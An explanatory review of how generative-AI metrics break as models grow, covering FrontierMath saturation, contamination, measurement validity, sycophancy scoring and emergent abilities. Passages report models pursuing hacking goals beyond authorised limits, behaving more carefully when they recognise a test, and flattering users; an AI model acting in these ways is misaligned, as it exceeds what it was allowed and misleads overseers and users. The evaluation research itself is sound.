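# Metrics and measurement methods for generative AI that stay reliable as models grow

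## What a metric for a generative model measures, and how growth breaks it

A generative model is an AI system that produces new text, images, computer code or sound in response to a request. The most familiar kind is the large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. It writes one token (a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and the software draws one, until the answer is complete. Developers, customers and governments want to know how good a model is, how it behaves, and whether this year's model improves on last year's. They mostly find out by testing the model and summarizing the results as a number, called a metric. Metrics for generative models tend to become less useful quickly, because the models keep growing while the tests stay the same.

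### Why open-ended output is hard to score

Earlier machine-learning systems were easier to evaluate than generative models. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. To test a spam filter, for instance, an engineer takes a few thousand emails that people have already labelled "spam" or "not spam" and counts how often the filter agrees with them. If a model instead summarises emails using a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has about 10^470 possible outputs of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many acceptable summaries to list, and two careful readers may well rank them differently.

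Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, identify two more problems. Developers design these systems for a wide and loosely specified range of uses, which makes it hard to specify what a test should measure, and evaluators have long drifted toward vague targets such as "general intelligence". The systems are also less deterministic than ordinary software. The same request can produce different answers, so a single answer is only a sample of what the model might have written.

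A common solution is to restrict the output to an answer that can be marked right or wrong, like a label. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, works this way. Under the rules in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code, but it has to submit a short Python function that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. This makes marking easy and consistent, but the score doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

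### The basic terms

Each FrontierMath problem is an item, meaning one question or task in a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the answers: Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, is a benchmark of 43 problems, two of them public and 41 private. A metric is the quantity an evaluator computes from the scored answers. The usual one is accuracy. Write xᵢ = 1 if the model gets item i right and xᵢ = 0 if it does not; then over n items

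accuracy = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and a model that solves 40 of the 41 private problems has an accuracy of 97.6%.

Even this simple average can measure two different things, as the US standards institute NIST points out. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on this particular set of items, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. People usually quote benchmark accuracy while making a claim about generalized accuracy.

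Capability is the best a model can do with suitable tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model launch announcement from September 2026, reports results on SRE-Bench, a test in which models work out the logic of a compiled program without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The 99.2% is closer to the model's capability, and the 88.0% is closer to what a user gets on the first try.

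A behavioural tendency is what a model does by default and how often, as distinct from what it is able to do. OpenAI gave its models hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete within the authorised limits, and counted how often each model pursued something outside those limits. Without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. These are OpenAI's own figures for its own products, but they illustrate a tendency rather than a capability, since a more capable model could have scored better or worse. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI code also has developers look beyond capabilities to propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact).

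A metric is reliable if repeating the measurement gives about the same result. The overall score can stay the same even when results on individual problems change. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of three expensive model settings, GPT-5 Pro took the 48 private problems of the original Tier 4 set twice and solved six each time, but it solved only four of them in both runs. The runs also used different harnesses (the software around a model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory and retries), which may account for some of the difference.

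Validity, which comes in several kinds, is whether a test measures the construct, or abstract quantity, that it claims to measure. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, gives the example of people making claims about a model's mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering maths problems. FrontierMath shows this gap. Models had solved a few of its Tier 4 problems at launch, but their solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but insufficiently justified, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote one of the problems, likewise said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts. Such a shortcut can work every time, which would make the score perfectly reliable even though it overstates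 the model's reasoning.

### How models grow

Generative models can grow in several ways, including in parameters, training data and training compute. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Training data is the text and other material the model learns from. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of data, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs roughly 6 × 10^24 operations.

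The remaining dimension is the compute a model spends on each answer, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning first. This complicates measurement because an evaluator can change the amount with a setting. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised its token limit for each model tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding the old limit. It then reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models.

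The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, a compute-heavy version, scored 31% on Tier 4, while GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting scored 17%. The comparison isn't like for like, because Epoch ran the Pro version by hand through the ChatGPT website. Still, a score clearly depends on the harness and budget as well as the model, so a table that lists only model names leaves out some of the differences between the runs.

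### Four ways growth breaks a metric

As models improve, their benchmark scores approach a ceiling. When MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics, came out in 2020, the best language model scored 43.9%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports later scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, close enough for the differences to be noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, calls this saturation, meaning that a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish between the top models.

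Graders cannot mark an answer they cannot follow. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that checking them will likely take months if not years. OpenAI soon withdrew three over a misplaced minus sign. Mihalis Dafermos, a Princeton expert on the mathematics of black holes, could not point to a specific flaw in several papers in his field because the writing was too vague to count as a proof a person could verify. Computer-checked proofs help, but a human expert still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

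Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, can turn a test of skill into a test of memory. On ExploitBench, where models turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, OpenAI reports scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built a new version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months, partly because of concern about contamination, and on it Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The new items may also be harder, so the drop cannot be attributed to contamination alone. Even if a model has not seen the items, it may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave more carefully than in ordinary use.

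The hardest failure to spot is a score that keeps rising while its link to the intended quantity weakens. Lee observes that most benchmarks consist of tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. A lot of real work involves other people, shifting goals and disagreement about whether the result was any good. These complications matter more as models take on longer tasks, and Lee expects the capabilities we can measure to diverge increasingly from the ones we care about. Training a model on the score itself can widen this gap and lead to over-optimisation, where a rising score no longer means a better result.

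### How fast it happens: FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in July 2025 to keep the benchmark difficult as models improved. According to 量子位, the problem writers were mostly mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on a research question and condensed the result into one problem that a program could check. Epoch suggested on its website that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. The best score at launch was about 5% according to 量子位, while Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3%, which works out to three of the 48 private problems. By September 2026 the best score was 97.6%.

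Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* report some of the intermediate steps. The percentages imply the following numbers of solved problems.

| Model | Score | Private problems solved | Problem set | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3% | 3 of 48 | original | Wolf |
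| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 | original | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (January 2026) | 31% | 15 of 48 | original | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | original | Epoch AI |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 88% | 36 of 41 | corrected | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | 40 of 41 | corrected | OpenAI |

The change of problem set matters because errors in the original set could lower a model's score. After OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, Epoch AI audited it, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. In June 2026, Epoch released a version that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. It corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. A correct answer to a faulty problem can score zero. If that had happened on all 19, no model could have scored above 62% on the original Tier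 4 set.

Some of the jump from 38% to 88% may come from the repairs, and only running the same model on both sets would show how much. But the repairs probably don't explain the whole rise, because scores also rose within each set. Before the correction, they went from 6.3% to 38%, though the later models had a token budget ten times larger. On the corrected set, The Decoder reported about 75% for GPT-5.5 in June, and scores reached 97.6% three months later.

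OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, with their solutions, so it is reasonable to suspect that the models had seen the answers. Epoch AI checked this for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those Epoch had held back. The difference was not statistically significant, and a leak would have produced a difference in the opposite direction. This result is reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro but doesn't rule out a leak affecting later models.

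Epoch has since declared Tier 4 saturated. A better model than Astra could gain one problem, or 2.4 percentage points, the same as the gap between two published scores for Claude Fable 5 (87.8% from OpenAI, 90.2% from 量子位). Scores on the next test are near the bottom again. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved conjectures to prove or disprove in the proof-checking language Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%.

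The same model therefore scores 97.6% on one mathematics benchmark and 3% on another, and the two scores alone don't show how to convert one into the other. Comparing models over several generations requires a common scale, so that a gain of a given size means the same thing before and after models solve nearly all the old items.

Developers also need a metric good enough to guide training, which is a stricter requirement. A grader that slightly prefers long answers will rank a few finished models in the wrong order. If developers train a model to maximize that grader's score, the model learns to write long answers.

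## Defining the quantity before measuring it

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how sycophantic a chatbot is, meaning how much it tells users what they want to hear. The question matters commercially, since OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update over this behaviour in 2025, but it is vague. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers have used the word for agreeing with false claims, endorsing the user's actions in a personal conflict, supporting the user's existing politics and failing to question how a user frames a request for advice. A model could do one of these all the time and another almost never. An evaluator who writes test questions before defining sycophancy picks one of these meanings without noticing.

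### From a word to a number

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things like democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and people define differently. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of generative AI face the same problem and should borrow the same solution. They adapt a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier developed for political science, which has four levels:

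1. The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a word.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition. It lists the observable signs to look for, called indicators, and states how they combine into a quantity.
3. The measurement instrument is whatever turns outputs into numbers, such as test items, instructions for graders and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the numbers themselves.

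Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every kind of insult. To systematise it, an evaluator might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and to a set of linguistic patterns such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Each pattern is an indicator, and the quantity is the total number of times the patterns occur. The instrument could be a team of trained annotators with written guidelines, and their counts would be the measurements.

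Machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test, without first defining precisely what the test should measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, came with only a general definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts. If two workers disagree, it's hard to tell whether one made a mistake or they had different definitions in mind. A written definition lets people debate the concept separately from the code, including people who can't read the code.

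Even after evaluators define a concept, the number they get depends on what they sample and what they count as an instance. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, describe a measurement task as finding the amount of a concept in instances from a population. They want evaluators to specify all of these, including the context of use. In their hypothetical example, the developers of a conversational search engine want to know how common stereotyping is in typical use. The developers will vastly overestimate it if they sample answers from red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. They also have to decide whether an instance is an answer alone or an answer together with the user's query, because an answer like "Yes, that's right" is harmless after some queries but not others.

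### Two definitions of sycophancy

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's false claim when the model is demonstrably able to give the right answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) examines praise that exceeds what the user's work deserves. Both are reasonable readings of "telling users what they want to hear", but they lead to different tests.

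| Level | Agreeing with a false claim | Praising too much |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Telling users what they want to hear | Telling users what they want to hear |
| Systematised concept | Endorsing a wrong answer to a question the model gets right when asked neutrally | Praising the user more than the quality of the work and the user's expected ability warrant |
| Instrument | Factual questions, asked neutrally and then with a user's wrong answer attached | Work of known quality from users of stated ability, with every sentence of the reply graded for praise |
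| Measurement | Share of known answers that the model gives up | Share of replies with excess praise |

Restricting a sycophancy measure to questions the model can answer correctly can change how models rank. Suppose two models are each asked the same 1,000 questions. Model A answers 800 correctly when asked neutrally and gives up 120 of those answers when the user suggests a wrong one. Model B answers 400 correctly and gives up 100. As a share of correct answers, that is 15% for A and 25% for B, so B is more sycophantic. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 12% for A and 10% for B, which reverses the order only because B has fewer correct answers to give up. With that denominator, measured sycophancy would rise as models learned more, even if they were no more likely to give up a correct answer.

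The direction of the change also matters. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models change their answers in mathematics and medicine when challenged, separates shifts from right to wrong from shifts from wrong to right. *PARROT* (2025) gives SycEval's overall sycophancy rate as about 58%, but most of those shifts were from wrong to right, which many people would call accepting a correction.

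Praise needs a more elaborate instrument, because the same compliment can suit a child and patronise an engineer. Vennemeyer and colleagues first add up the strength of the praise in a reply, P. They then estimate the warranted praise, W, from the quality of the user's contribution, V, and the user's expected ability, E, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

excess praise = max(0, P − W)

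Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α, β₀ and β₁ are parameters the researchers fit to human judgments. They do this separately for praise of the person, the process and the result, then take a weighted sum. The following example uses the invented values α = 1, β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 3. A five-year-old with E = 0.1 and an engineer with E = 0.95 both solve the same easy arithmetic problem, so V = 1, and both receive praise of strength 0.6. The child warrants praise of strength 0.85, so there is no excess. The engineer warrants only 0.30, so the excess is 0.30.

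The extra work seems to improve the measurement. The finished score ranked a reply that human annotators had called excessive above one they had not about 92% of the time. GPT-5.4, used as a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) without this framework, did so 70% of the time. However, the annotators were two of the researchers, and two veteran schoolteachers who received only the definition of praise agreed with them less well. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, averaged 0.454 between the teachers and the researchers and was 0.581 between the two teachers. What counts as excessive praise is partly a matter of taste, so a better formula won't remove all the disagreement.

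Models can also rank differently under different definitions. Syco-bench has separate sycophancy tests for picking sides, mirroring the user's position, favouring the user's ideas over someone else's and accepting delusional statements. *PARROT* reports correlations between these tests below 0.3, so a model's score on one accounts for less than 9% of the variation in another. These low correlations make a single sycophancy ranking hard to defend, but they don't prove that the behaviours are unrelated, because noisy tests would also produce them.

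Even with one definition, the choice of questions can affect the measured rate more than the choice of model does. Overall, Vennemeyer and colleagues found excess praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.1% from GPT-5.4. Claude's rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions. Its rate would be about 21% on a test with equal numbers of each, and about 4.5% on a test with nine chemistry questions for every moral reasoning question.

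### Checking whether the measurement is valid

Wallach and colleagues describe several kinds of validity, each based on different evidence. Content validity concerns whether the definition and the items cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else. Researchers can check it by showing both to people who know the subject and asking what is missing. In the example of demeaning text, people with disabilities might object that the list of patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational".

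To check convergent validity, an evaluator runs the same models through other tests of the same concept and sees whether the results agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were usable for the comparison. Benchmarks for the same capability ranked the models fairly consistently, but correlations among benchmarks for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content were often near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, since a word like "bias" may cover several distinct things. Still, a buyer who compares two models on one bias benchmark can't assume that another would rank them the same way.

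Discriminant validity requires that scores not track tests of something else. In one item from BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Safety scores are often hard to separate from general capability.

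Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. Two sycophancy tests could therefore agree only because both use a model judge. A convergence check is more convincing if the tests use different scoring formats.

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts something outside the test. An evaluator could record praise scores before release, then see whether the models with high scores later draw more complaints about flattery. This is probably the most persuasive check for a developer, and also the slowest because it needs a released product.

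Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the measurements. Checking it means working out who will use the number, what they will do to improve it and who might lose out. If a developer trained a model to minimise all changes of answer under pressure, including the changes from wrong to right that SycEval counts, the model could learn to keep its wrong answers when challenged.

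### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark designers carefully define what they are measuring. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its designers' claims.

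Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the articles had a widely agreed definition. For 61.2%, the concept combined several abilities, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Reusing such data can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, an exam that bans calculators will use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's scores on those problems won't predict its performance on larger numbers.

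Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of validity. In 35.2%, the benchmark was compared with others on a similar subject, which is the first step in checking convergence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues turn these findings into a checklist of eight recommendations: define the concept, measure only that concept, sample representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity.

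Most articles in the review had a single primary reviewer, and agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524) on the 46 that two people reviewed. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests that AI companies release without peer review.

### One metric for many groups of people

A definition can work well for a product's first users and badly for its later ones. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) bases an argument about model growth on this point. A scaling law is a regular relationship between a model's performance and its size, training data or compute. Researchers observe it in a metric computed on a sample of data, but often present it as a claim about the model's quality for everyone.

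A metric reflects the people whose data the evaluator sampled. As a system spreads and its evaluation data grows, the data covers more groups. These groups may want different things from a model, in which case no single metric represents quality for all of them. The risk that the main metric misrepresents quality for some group therefore grows with scale, and optimising that metric makes the problem worse.

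Averages can hide poor results for minorities. Suppose a model overpraises 5% of the time with a group that makes up 90% of its users and 25% of the time with everyone else, for an average of 7%. For its successor, the rates are 3% and 35%. The average falls to 6.2% even though the new model is worse for the smaller group. Reporting results by group would reveal this. It would not solve the further problem that groups may disagree about how much praise is too much, since norms for praise vary between cultures.

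Diaz and Madaio's case is mainly conceptual, and they don't show quality falling for particular communities across a series of models as the data grows. Their argument is stronger for behaviour that depends on social norms, where the risk seems real enough to plan for. People in different countries may want different amounts of praise, for example, but they have little reason to disagree about whether a proof is correct.

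One answer is to use several metrics, let each community help choose its own, and report the result for the worst-off group using that group's metric. Vennemeyer and colleagues' praise score could be adapted for this, because an evaluator can refit its parameters to judgments from another culture. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, suggest breaking unfairness into the harm or benefit at stake, the factors that shouldn't affect who receives it, and the factors that may. This shows people which part they disagree about, though it doesn't settle the disagreement.

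None of these answers scales easily. Nobody can list every relevant group, and participatory methods developed around town halls and workshops. Diaz and Madaio also warn that some groups hold toxic values, so an evaluator can't adopt every group's standard. Simulating the users is cheaper but introduces its own errors. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

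### Whether there is time to do this

One objection to defining the quantity first is that it takes too long. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months, and a team that spends a year on definitions may finish after the models it wanted to compare are gone. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) gives this objection some support. It cites studies in which practitioners needed several rounds to reconcile their idea of a criterion with the scores they got.

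Weidinger and colleagues accept that measurement takes several rounds and propose organising evaluation around that. They use car safety as a precedent. The industry first blamed accidents on drivers, then turned to seatbelts and the "crashworthiness" of the car, and in Europe later widened this to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. At each stage people had a usable measure, and experience on the road showed what it left out. For generative AI, evaluators would compare test results with what happens after release. If a model writes code that runs but users often misunderstand and misapply it, the next version of the test should also measure legibility.

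They also propose that metrics track performance in real use, including how people interact with a system. As of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations covered that interaction. Their other proposal is to build lasting institutions, similar to the US agencies that test drugs and cars, with shared tools and incident databases. These would need funding. In 2022, a single run of HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

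The objection is strongest against predictive checks, which have to wait for deployment, and weak against writing a definition. Writing a page that states what counts as sycophancy, in which conversations and for which users, takes little work compared with running a benchmark. The definition should also stay usable when the test questions change, since "gives up an answer it knows" means the same thing for a much stronger model that needs harder questions. Some of the other checks are getting easier too. Desai and colleagues released their data, so designers of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings.

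Refining the definition in rounds has a drawback that Weidinger and colleagues' examples don't show. Whenever the definition changes, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, and a fall in measured sycophancy may only mean that the evaluator now counts fewer behaviors as sycophantic. Evaluators can address this by numbering each version of the definition and testing at least a few models under both the old and the new one. They need to do this promptly, because a developer may withdraw the older models.

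## Choosing a score that changes smoothly as models grow

Some scores for the same quantity make progress look much more sudden than others. If only a perfect answer earns credit, several generations of models can score close to zero while they steadily improve, and the next one can seem to acquire the skill all at once. Developers want to avoid such surprises because they test ideas on small, cheap models before paying to train a large one.

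### Log-loss and perplexity

The smoothest common score comes from the probabilities a language model assigns to the next token. An evaluator takes some text the model hasn't seen, looks up the probability p that the model gave each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms. Over n tokens,

log-loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-loss)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.25, the log-loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Models split text into tokens differently, so evaluators who compare model families often use bits per byte, which divides the total loss (with logarithms in base 2) by the length of the text in bytes.

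Log-loss falls predictably as models grow, roughly following a power law in which each tenfold increase in scale cuts the loss by about the same proportion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites loss curves that span more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss falls smoothly partly because it reflects very small improvements. A model that raises the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.02 will still almost always write something else, but its loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 3.9. Over millions of tokens, these small gains average out to a smooth curve.

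Log-loss on general text is much less informative about how useful a model is, especially after developers train it to follow instructions. People on a web forum often respond to a question with a joke or another question, whereas a chatbot should answer it. Training a model to answer can therefore make it more useful but worse at predicting forum text. Log-loss also weights every token equally, although a few tokens may determine whether a solution is correct.

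Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models by loss on web text and by accuracy on six hard benchmarks in subjects such as competition maths and graduate-level science. The rank correlation between loss and accuracy averaged only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe two models that matched in perplexity but differed greatly on particular tasks.

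### Whether abilities emerge suddenly

Loss curves are smooth, but benchmark scores sometimes jump as models grow. In an early example that Berti and colleagues cite, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

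Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of an exact match is p^L. For an answer of 10 tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Log-loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 10 are right |
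|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

If token errors were independent, a model that gets each token right half the time would have an exact-match score of about 0.001 on ten-token answers. On a test with 100 items, it would score zero about nine times out of ten and appear to have no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent, but this calculation gives curves that look like the published jumps.

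They then rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family using edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer. The earlier jump became a smooth curve, even though the outputs were the same. Adding more test items also showed that the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores: exact match, and whether the model's most probable multiple-choice option was correct.

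Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that log-loss improved even among small models whose benchmark scores stayed near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because it didn't let anyone predict the model size at which the benchmark score would rise.

Partial credit can also reward useless answers. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. The answer 2724 is one edit away from correct but off by 7,000. Someone who uses a model to add up invoices needs every digit to be right, so for them the jump in exact-match accuracy is real, because it marks the point at which the model becomes worth using.

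Some jumps persist under smooth scores. In one experiment in the survey, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the models stayed near chance until their pre-training loss fell below a threshold, then improved abruptly. The pattern remained under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found sharp transitions, visible in the loss itself, in how much the models memorised.

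Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits parts of both accounts. They trained hundreds of small models of each size on an addition task, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned the general method and those that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model per size could therefore see either a jump or a smooth curve, depending on the seeds. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous loss.

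The researchers saw something similar in larger models. They reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, then continued training it in 80 separate runs on a mix containing 10% MMLU questions. Some runs ended near 0% on MMLU because the model had failed to learn the answer format, while the rest reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A version three times larger consistently scored around chance or better. It is still unclear how much of this applies to the largest models, which are too expensive to train 80 times.

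By contrast, according to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump with model size on any of them. However, pooling models with different designs and training data could smooth out a jump that happens within one model family.

By 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms. All-or-nothing scoring is a good explanation for jumps on long answers scored by exact match, but a weaker one for jumps in general. A jump in an exact-match score is therefore weak evidence that a model has suddenly changed, though a model's abilities may not improve smoothly even when its loss does.

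### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so errors don't have to compound over many tokens. Accuracy on these tests is still hard to predict from small models. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the reason in the calculation itself, which has four steps:

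1. Take the log-probability the model gives the correct option, out of everything it could have written.
2. Convert this to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, so that they add up to 1.
4. Mark the item correct if the correct option has the highest probability.

For every item, they measured how closely the score at each step tracked training compute across a family of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of items at the first step. That share fell to about 40% after the third step and fell further after the fourth. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

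Predicting accuracy on a multiple-choice question requires knowing how the model divides probability among the wrong options, as well as how much it gives the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If it divides the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it gives 0.5 to one wrong option, it answers incorrectly.

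A larger model can assign the correct option a higher probability and still get the question wrong. Suppose a small model gives 0.30 to the correct option and 0.25 to a tempting wrong one, and a larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The log-loss on the correct option improves, but accuracy on that item falls from 1 to 0. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together with compute, though with a very wide spread. These effects don't necessarily cancel out over many questions.

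The Brier score doesn't solve the problem, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. This also makes Du and colleagues' result harder to interpret, since an abrupt change in the Brier score need not mean an abrupt change in the probability of the correct answer. The log-probability of the correct option is better for forecasting. Forecasting a model's accuracy might require a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, and it's uncertain whether such trends would extrapolate.

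### Forecasting a large model from small ones

Developers often forecast in two stages. They predict the loss on a task's correct answers from training compute, then predict accuracy from that loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead fits accuracy directly to compute. Both kinds of forecast can fail. Patel and colleagues cite a study in which only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolated reliably. Forecasting is difficult partly because some scores rise steadily with scale, others level off, and some get worse, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. That paper makes its forecasts with a neural network trained on the accuracy curves of earlier models. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

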